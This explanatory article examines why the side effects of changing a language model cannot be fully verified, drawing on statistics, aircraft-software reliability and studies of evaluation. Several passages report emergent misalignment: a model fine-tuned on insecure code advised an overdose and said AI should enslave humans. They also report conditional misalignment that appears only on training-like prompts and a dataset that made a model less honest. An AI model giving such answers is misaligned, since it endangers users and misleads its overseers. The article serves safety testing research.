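# Why the side effects of changing a language model cannot be exhaustively verified

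## Side effects of an intervention and the size of the space to be checked

A large language model takes a text and computes the probability that each *token*, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, comes next. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same input can therefore produce different answers, so a full description of how a model responds to an input is a probability distribution over answers.

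Developers usually change a model after its first training. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Knowledge editing overwrites selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about a particular fact. Unlearning tries to remove an ability or all knowledge of a topic, such as Harry Potter. Steering alters the model's computation while it runs, without changing the weights. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the model's internal activations at every token, and calls that multiple the steering strength. Prompting only puts an instruction before the user's text.

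An intervention on a language model may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3 with a copy in which they had edited ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. When given the opening of a text about an entertainer, the edited copy often described the person as a political figure with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union.

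Write p₁(y | x) for the probability that the original model gives answer y to input x, and p₂(y | x) for the same probability in the changed model. A *side effect*, also called spillover, is a difference between these two conditional distributions that nobody intended the intervention to cause. Taken literally this is too strict to be useful, since a change to the weights nudges almost every probability in almost every context. What people care about is behaviour. So fix a behaviour, such as recommending a crime, and a *judge*: a person, program or second language model that returns J(x, y) = 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The *elicitation probability* on input x is then

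q(x) = Σ p(y | x) · J(x, y),

with the sum running over all possible answers y, and the side effect on x is q₂(x) − q₁(x). For a lost ability the difference is negative. A flat claim of "no side effects" is a claim about this difference for every input and every behaviour outside the intended change.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer in the data contained a security hole and no warning about it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reprints one of the requests, for a web form where users can enter a bio, a location and a website. The training worked as intended. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of cases, while the original almost never did.

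The team then asked questions unrelated to code. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the changed model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The changed model suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who was bored. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

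Two controls narrow down the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment in the tests. A model trained on the same insecure answers also showed none when the team had rewritten the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The flawed code alone therefore does not account for the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. Training on only 500 distinct examples produced little misalignment, and the rate went up when the model had to answer in the format of code.

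The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Both figures are correct, but the rate depends on the model and on the *prompt bank*, the fixed set of inputs used to compare the two models. El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 openly available models they tested showed it in both training runs.

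The size of a measured side effect also depends on which model the changed one is compared with. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with all three versions and scored answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 93.2 before fine-tuning, 95.7 after training on secure code and 67.7 after training on insecure code. For Alibaba's Qwen3 the scores were 93.1, 82.1 and 61.0, so training on harmless code lowered that model's score by 11 points. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the gap between the insecure and secure versions, which is right for isolating the effect of the bad code. Someone who has to vouch for a changed model needs to compare it with the original, because the whole drop affects users, whatever caused it.

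### Counting the inputs

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is small by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of possible ten-token outputs as 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷. There are as many possible inputs of that length, and going through them at a billion per second would take around 3 × 10³⁰ years. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, the remaining 10²⁷ would still take some 30 billion years.

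Ten tokens is a short sentence. With the same vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. For a model that accepts 100,000 tokens, the exponent is around 470,000.

Real use adds more inputs to check. In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next input, so the original and changed models soon receive different inputs even if the user types the same words. A model with tools also takes in search results, files and error messages that neither the user nor the tester wrote. Outputs depend on sampling settings too. A higher temperature, for example, makes unlikely tokens more likely. Steering strength also varies. Wang and colleagues tuned it separately for each vector to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%, and finding no side effects at one strength does not show that there are none at another. With five temperatures and twenty strengths, a tester would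 have to run the full set of inputs on a hundred versions of the changed model.

### How a search misses a side effect

A tester may never try an input on which the behaviour changes. Pope and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. Their method has one language model describe how the original and changed models' answers differ, then checks whether a second can use that description to tell new answers apart. On prompts about 135 personality traits and attitudes, no description passed the check, so a tester with only those prompts would have reported no side effects. On a set of texts to complete, many of them about named people and things, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed. The changed model more often left blanks, stayed vague or got facts wrong.

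Even if the test bank includes an input that can reveal a side effect, the revealing answer may be too rare to appear in the sample. If an input elicits a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a hundred sampled answers have about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from finding bad inputs, because an entirely benign prompt can produce a failure through random sampling alone. They note that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

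A side effect can also be missed because nobody has a judge for the answer that shows it. Costa and Vicente also ran their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and found no statistically detectable loss after insecure-code training in any of four model families. If MMLU had been the only check, all four changed models would have passed. Editing the ten facts in Llama 3 likewise barely changed its scores on yes-or-no questions, although its free text had drifted.

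Building the right judge requires guessing the behaviour beforehand, and people are not good at this. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by chance, and the AI safety researchers they surveyed before publication rated the results highly surprising. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine-learning researchers training datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. The datasets came from a project that searches for surprising cases, so the effects of ordinary data may well be easier to predict. Still, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues consider the space of potential side effects too large to check, and their examples include a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's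 Claude Opus 4.7 less honest in deployment.

A tester detects a side effect only if an input that can trigger it is drawn, the model shows it, and the judge recognises it, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose that a side effect touches 1% of the inputs a tester draws, that its elicitation probability on those inputs is 5%, and that the judge recognises half of the cases. The tester will then see a flagged answer in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025 of the samples, or one in 4,000. More sampling can make up for small factors, but not for a factor of zero, which occurs when an input type is missing from the bank or a behaviour has no judge.

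### Three meanings of coverage

*Coverage* is the share of possible inputs, expected use (inputs weighted by how often they occur in practice), or kinds of behaviour that a search has examined. The word means little unless one specifies which.

In an invented example, a public library runs an AI assistant. Two hundred questions about opening hours, renewals and fines, each ten tokens long, make up 90% of what visitors ask. The library has also listed 40 kinds of behaviour it wants to know about, including wrong facts, rudeness and political bias. One tester runs the 200 common questions and checks only whether the facts are right. Another writes five prompts that visitors are unlikely to type for each of the 40 kinds of behaviour.

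| Test | Possible ten-token inputs | Expected use | Listed kinds of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 common questions, checked for facts | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 90% | 1 of 40 |
| 200 unusual prompts, five per kind | at most 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | close to 0% | 40 of 40 |

Both testers could honestly report high coverage. The first would miss a changed model that had become rude to people asking about fines, and the second might miss a wrong closing time that half the visitors receive. The denominators also differ in how precisely we can know them. Anyone can calculate the number of possible inputs, but expected use has to be estimated from logs or forecasts. There is no complete list of kinds of behaviour, so "40 of 40" covers only the library's list, and we don't know how much of the real variety that list captures.

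### Possible in principle, and what sampling offers instead

The question is still decidable, unlike the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no procedure can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and room for n of them has V + V² + … + Vⁿ possible contexts, which is a finite number, and a computer stores the probabilities to a fixed number of digits. One could therefore run the original and changed models on every context, compare their next-token probabilities, and list every context where they differ. Two models that agree in every context also give every answer the same probability, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The comparison covers tool results too, because they enter the context as tokens.

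*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies a related question, whether any input makes a model give a certain output, and likewise treats bounded context length and fixed-width arithmetic as decidable cases. State space models differ in design from the transformers behind most chatbots, but the counting argument above does not depend on the design. Enumeration is possible in principle in these cases, but the exponents above show that it would take an unattainable amount of computation. Even a finished enumeration would only list differences, and someone would still have to decide which of them amount to a behaviour worth reporting.

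Sampling is still informative, partly for a statistical reason. If the tester draws inputs at random from expected use, the average rate of a behaviour in the sample estimates its average rate in use, however many inputs are possible. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. This is true regardless of how language models work, but only for averages over the distribution that the tester drew from.

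Conclusions about inputs outside that distribution depend on their similarity to the inputs tested. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so a change that shows on one input tends to show on related ones. Pope and colleagues used a prompt to give a model one of 36 personas, then looked for that persona using only prompts written for the other 35. They recovered it in every run, and on average 65% of those unrelated groups of prompts revealed it. Emergent misalignment was discoverable for the same reason. Its effect is so broad that it reaches questions about boredom, so it can be found by reading the answers to almost any set of open-ended questions.

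The inference from similar inputs fails when the side effect is narrow, as with the Harry Potter model, or when it depends on a cue that the bank lacks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models that looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompts resembled the training data. The inference can also fail between training runs. Three of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became significantly misaligned in one run but not in the other, though only the random seed differed. The underlying difficulty is that testers judge similarity by topic and wording, or with a program that compares the meanings of texts, whereas the inference depends on whether the changed model processes two inputs alike. A tester who sees only the answers cannot check that for an input nobody has tried.

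## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random from expected use, runs the changed model once on each, and never sees the behaviour in question. The true rate of the behaviour could still be above zero, and how high it could be depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Let r be the rate of the behaviour, meaning its elicitation probability averaged over the inputs from which the tester draws. One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − r, so n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% *upper confidence bound* is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

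(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of endoscopic operations. The paper advises using the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

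At 95% confidence, a thousand trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 bad answers a day in a service that gives a million. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

The same expression gives the chance that a test catches a behaviour at all, which is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

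| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that this many trials would reveal a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | over 99.99% |

So if ten testers each ran 1,000 trials on a model with a 1-in-10,000 behaviour, about nine of them would report a clean result.

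A single failure in n trials raises the bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, though it also proves that the behaviour exists. The larger setback comes if the developer then repairs the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run without failures. The warning applies at least as well to a language model, because another round of fine-tuning can have side effects of its own. The count of trials without failures starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

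### What earlier knowledge can add

The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure. Whatever the true failure rate is, a tester who follows the rule will report a bound below that rate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely different rates were before the test.

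*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) that shows how much that opinion matters. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent comes out, and none of the first 167 patients reacts to it. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients reacted, so this result is weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

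Winkler and his co-authors then take a Bayesian approach. They start from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible rates, and update it on the 167 patients. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit is nearly the same as under the rule of three. With another standard prior, also meant to express ignorance, the limit is about 1.1%. With a prior that is centred on the old agent's risk and puts a 95% chance on the new risk being below 0.75%, the limit is 0.11%. The limits differ by up to a factor of 16, although the data are the same.

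Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they know instead of a supposedly neutral prior. That seems right for contrast agents, but it is harder to apply to a changed model. The natural prior would be centred on the original model's rate, which assumes that the intervention probably left the behaviour unchanged, and that is what is in dispute. Before the experiments that trained GPT-4o on insecure code, such a prior would have put the trained model's rate of misaligned answers near zero.

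A developer's record of successful changes also leaves doubt about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. If we start out knowing nothing about its success rate, the probability that the next use succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten fine-tuning runs without side effects, the eleventh therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of causing some. This estimate assumes that the eleventh run resembles the first ten and that the developer was right that none of those had side effects.

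### The precedent of aircraft software

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They note that even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

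Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates, using a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Establishing a median life of 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, unless the observer was nearly convinced beforehand.

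There is one exception in Butler and Finelli's analysis, and language models partly fall under it. The calculation changes if a system receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. For a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on it, the expected wait shrinks to 16 days. They set the case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs every second. A tester of a language model does not have to wait for users to type, and can run thousands of copies at once. What remains is the cost. A bound of one in a billion requires 3 billion clean answers, and at 500 tokens each the model would have to generate 1.5 trillion tokens. Something also has to judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli observe that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. (Importance sampling can lower the number of answers needed, at the price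 of further assumptions.)

Mechanical engineers can also test a part under heavier loads than it will meet in use and infer that it will survive ordinary ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress that a tester could increase. In response to this difficulty, the guidelines of the time for airliner software set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good development practice, while British nuclear guidance told plant designers never to assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

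### Detecting an increase over the original model

A side effect is a difference between the changed model and the original, so a bound on the changed model's rate is not enough to establish one. Comparing the two models' bounds can mislead, because each bound depends on the size of the test. If the original model passed all of 10,000 trials and the changed model passed all of 1,000, the bounds are 0.03% and 0.3%, a tenfold gap due entirely to the number of trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three on this ground, because decision makers who use it to compare interventions may end up with incoherent assessments.

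The comparison needs a test of its own. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rates in the original and the changed model, and let the tester collect n answers from each. The usual formula for the required n is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

The first constant, z_α, sets how often the test raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 1.96. The second constant sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it is real. For 80% power, this constant is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

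If the original model shows a behaviour in 1 of 100,000 answers and the changed model shows it in 2 of 100,000, then n = 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million answers per model. A test of that size should find about 24 cases from the original model and 47 from the changed one. Random variation in the gap between these counts has a standard deviation of a little over 8. The expected gap of 23 or 24 is 2.8 times that, which matches the required 1.96 + 0.84.

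| Original model | Changed model | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

Detecting a doubling in the rate of bad answers takes a sample of roughly 23.5 divided by the original rate, about eight times what the rule of three requires to bound that rate in a single model. Smaller relative increases require far larger samples. A rise from 1% to 1.1% would add a thousand bad answers a day in a service that gives a million answers a day, but a test that most developers would consider large has little chance of detecting it.

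### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

Suppose the tester has 10,000 answers from each model and finds the behaviour 20 times in the original and 28 times in the changed model. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.25, meaning that if the rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about a quarter of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to +0.22 percentage points. At a million answers a day, the upper end would mean around 2,200 additional bad answers daily. The tester writes "no significant difference", which a reader may well take to mean that the rates are the same, even though the interval includes an increase of that size.

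A significance test assumes there is no difference unless the evidence for one is strong. This suits a scientist who wants to claim a discovery, but it is unsuitable for a developer who wants to claim safety, because a smaller and sloppier test is more likely to find no significant difference. With ten answers per model, almost any intervention would pass.

An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the increase r₂ − r₁ is at least some margin δ. Before seeing the data, the tester sets δ to the largest acceptable increase. The tester then computes a one-sided 95% upper limit for r₂ − r₁ and claims equivalence only if that limit is below δ. If a decrease would matter too, as with a lost ability, the lower limit must also be above −δ.

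With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the test above fails because the upper limit is 0.19. The data establish neither a difference nor its absence, so the tester should report that the test was too small. If both models really had a rate of 0.2%, the tester would need about 25,000 answers from each for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 0.1 points. If both had a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the margin were the same size, the tester would need 1.2 million answers from each. The margin can't be derived from statistics because it depends on the behaviour being tested. An increase of 0.1 points may be trivial for clumsy phrasing but intolerable for advice on overdoses.

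### Many behaviours at once

A claim that a change has no side effects covers many behaviours, and medicine has never found a good way to test for harms that aren't specified in advance. *Adverse drug effects and the controlled clinical trial* points out that a controlled trial can examine only adverse effects that somebody anticipated and that occur often enough to be studied in a trial of practical size.

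Testing a long list of behaviours also tends to produce false alarms. If an intervention changed none of the 135 traits in the persona bank of Pope and colleagues and a tester checked each at the 5% level, about seven would look changed by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 99.9%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a trait counts as changed only if its p-value is 0.00037 or lower. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are related. It also raises z_α from 1.96 to 3.56. The tester then needs 5.8 million answers per model, instead of 2.4 million, to find the doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Staying at 2.4 million would cut the power from 80% to 22%.

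The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to a chosen level q, such as 5%. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k · q/m, and reports the first k. Suppose the four smallest p-values from 50 tests are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.0039, and all the others are above 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.001, so only the first difference is reported. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the threshold for the fourth value is 0.004, so all four are reported. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

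Pope and colleagues apply this procedure with q = 5% to the differences that their language model proposes. For a Llama 3.1 model retrained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a drastic intervention, 108 of the 135 proposed differences on the persona bank passed, give or take 2.5. For the model with ten edited facts, 41 passed, give or take 12. The spread is probably wider for the second model because many of its subtler differences lie close to the threshold, where a test with limited power detects or misses them by chance.

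Both corrections protect against false alarms by letting more real differences go unreported. That is reasonable when the goal is to show that a change had side effects. But a stricter correction also makes it easier to claim that there were none, so a clean result after a strict correction deserves less trust than the word "corrected" suggests.

Someone who tests many behaviours separately should adjust the upper bounds. If 40 behaviours are tested on separate sets of n prompts and no failures appear, each bound has to be ln(40/0.05)/n, or 6.7/n instead of 3/n, for all 40 to hold together with 95% confidence. No adjustment is necessary if the judge checks every answer for all 40 behaviours. A clean run of n answers then bounds the rate at which *any* listed behaviour appears at 3/n, and no single behaviour can be more frequent than all of them together. Adding up 40 separate bounds would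 be far too pessimistic, since 40 clean runs would be practically impossible if every rate were at its limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this compounding as another objection to the rule of three.

### Repeated and similar prompts

The calculations so far assume independent trials. Trials from a prompt bank are often not independent, because a tester samples several answers to each prompt or writes ten variants of one question. An input that does not elicit the behaviour the first time is less likely than a new input to elicit it the second time, so repeating it adds less information.

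A common correction uses the *effective sample size*. With n answers in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between the outcomes within a group,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 prompts with ten answers each and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1.6%. Treating all 1,000 as independent would give 0.3%. If some prompts always elicit the behaviour and the rest never do, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is only 100, the number of prompts. The formula is approximate when failures are rare, and a run without failures provides no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count prompts rather than answers.

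Sampling each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama initially gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, but to more of them from about 1,000 samples per request onwards. The ranking of an original and a changed model could reverse in the same way, so a comparison based on one answer per prompt may show a side effect in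 the wrong direction.

The best way to sample answers depends on what the tester wants to show. To estimate the average failure rate in use from a fixed number of answers, it is best to sample one answer to each of as many different inputs as possible. Showing that a particular request is safe requires many answers to that request, and even 10,000 without a failure give only an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for that request alone.

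### Errors made by the judge

For rare behaviours, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 answers shows the behaviour and that the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. A million answers would then produce about 10 real cases and 1,000 false alarms. A developer who sees only the flag rate of 0.1% will overestimate how common the behaviour is by a factor of about 100. If the developer knows that the judge wrongly flags answers at about the same rate, they may dismiss all the flags as noise.

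In general, if the judge recognises a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, it flags

s · r + f · (1 − r)

of all answers. If s and f are known, the tester can solve this for r. But the correction is only as good as the estimate of f. To measure a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, the tester would have to run the judge on 10 million answers already known to be harmless.

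False alarms also make it harder to compare two models. If the judge errs equally often on both, its errors cancel on average but still add random variation, so detecting the increase from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 160 million answers per model instead of 2.4 million. If the error rates differ, the comparison can show a side effect that doesn't exist. For example, an intervention that makes a model's style slightly blunter might raise the false-positive rate from 1.0 to 1.1 per thousand, which would look like an increase ten times as large as the real one. Pope and colleagues hide from their judge which model wrote each answer, which prevents bias based on the model's identity but not errors that depend on style.

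A high estimate of the judge's false-positive rate makes a real side effect easier to dismiss, so it is not clearly the cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues took up a similar problem after the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, following some 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a conservative upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the test's false-positive rate. At that rate, and for a disorder that affects 1 in 250,000 babies, the probability that she was ill is 1.8%. With the average rate from their Bayesian analysis, it is 5.3%, almost three times as high.

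False alarms are usually handled by checking the flagged answers again. If a test flags a thousand answers out of a million, people can read them all. A second language model could check them instead, but the combined error rate isn't simply the product of the two models' error rates. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program were run on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation Littlewood and Strigini give is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Two language models with similar training probably misjudge the same ambiguous answers too.

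Rechecking the flagged answers does not find the real cases that the judge missed. If the judge recognises only a share s of real cases, a clean run bounds the true rate at 3/(s · n), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the bound. The tester has to measure s on real examples, and for a rare behaviour there may be very few. By the rule of three, a judge that recognises all of 30 known examples could still miss almost 10% of cases, even if the unknown cases resemble the known ones.

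### The inputs to which the bound applies

The numbers in these calculations apply only to the input distribution the tester sampled from. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. They note that the same operating system fails at very different rates at different sites, and that nobody then knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

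The differences between a language model's environments can look minor. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test that finds no failures with one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to another.

A mismatch in the mix of topics can be just as serious. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts in the bank is a medical question, compared with 1 in 20 in use. A thousand random draws from the bank contain one medical question on average, but 37% of the time they contain none, so a changed model that got every medical question wrong would pass the test that often. The tester would then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct for the bank, but 5% of the answers users received would be wrong.

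If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then n trials without a failure give an upper bound of w · 3/n on the failure rate in use. In the medical example w is at least 50, so 1,000 trials without a failure give a bound of 15% at best. If users send a kind of input that the test bank leaves out, no finite w exists and the formula gives no bound.

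## Choosing the inputs and behaviours to compare

No prompt bank contains every kind of input, so a tester has to choose which kinds to include. The tester also has to choose which behaviours the judge should look for. A standard benchmark fixes both in advance. In the method of Pope and colleagues, a language model proposes the behaviours after reading answers from both models. The prompts still come from a fixed bank, and the results depend heavily on which bank is used.

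### From a prompt bank to a validated difference

The team used three banks of prompts. Anthropic's persona bank has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits and attitudes, such as agreeableness or interest in science, and each prompt asks the model whether it would say one of the statements. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. Amazon's BOLD has the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences, from articles on subjects such as professions, religions and political ideologies, for the model to finish.

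The method compares behaviour on groups of similar prompts, because a difference on a single prompt might come from a quirk of its wording, and a comparison over a whole bank of prompts could hide an effect on only one topic. The persona bank is already divided by trait. For the other two banks, a program represents the meaning of each prompt as a vector and groups prompts with nearby vectors, which gives 15 groups for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

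Both models use the same sampling settings and write at most 112 tokens per answer. They also answer the same prompts, because otherwise a difference in topic could be mistaken for a difference between the models. Pope and colleagues raise this objection against Report Cards and VibeCheck, two earlier tools that use a language model to read other models' free text and describe how they behave. They also object that neither tool rigorously tests its descriptions statistically.

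The prompts in each group are then split into two sets. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model to prompts in one set and describes how their content differs in at most about 100 words. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, receives this description with one prompt and answer from the other set, with no sign of which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how strongly the answer resembles GPT-5's description of the original model. A description that fits only the answers GPT-5 read will fail, because the judge rates answers to different prompts.

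In the case studies, the judge scores 120 to 400 answers per description, half from each model. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the changed model. A useless description gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1. With N answers, the AUC of a useless description varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3N), which gives a p-value for any measured AUC. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then selects the descriptions that count as validated.

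A validated description helps a judge tell the two models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong. GPT-5 tends to combine differences in tone, style and content into one description, because the combination separates the models better than any single feature would. GPT-5 and the judge cost about nine cents per description, or about $18 for all 200 groups.

### Different banks, different side effects

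Pope and colleagues applied the method to a Llama 3.1 model retrained on reasoning traces, the Llama 3 model with ten edited facts, and the Llama 2 model that was supposed to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

| Intervention | Persona bank (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
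| Retraining on reasoning traces | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Editing ten facts | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

On the persona bank, retraining on reasoning traces changed far more than editing ten facts did. The order is reversed on BOLD, where the edited model showed differences in 75% of the groups and the retrained one in 51%. Part of the reversal may come from sample size, since the judge scored 200 answers per description for the edited model and only 120 for the retrained one. Still, a developer could reach opposite conclusions about which intervention was milder, depending on which bank they used.

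The strongest difference in the edited model is also one of the most local. GPT-5's description, that entertainers turn into political figures, has an AUC of 0.88 on the group of prompts where GPT-5 found it, but only 0.56 on the other BOLD groups. Without prompts about entertainers, the comparison might well have missed it. The drift did reach other subjects in some form, since in another group the edited model turned prompts about Oprah Winfrey and a baseball award into stories about political dissent.

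The zero for unlearning was not due to a small sample. The judge scored 400 answers per description for this model, more than for either of the others, and the mean AUC on the persona bank was 0.50, the value for guessing. BOLD revealed a difference presumably because answering its prompts requires facts about named people and things, which is close to what the unlearning was meant to remove. None of the BOLD descriptions mentions Harry Potter. The effect is mild, with AUCs no higher than 0.64.

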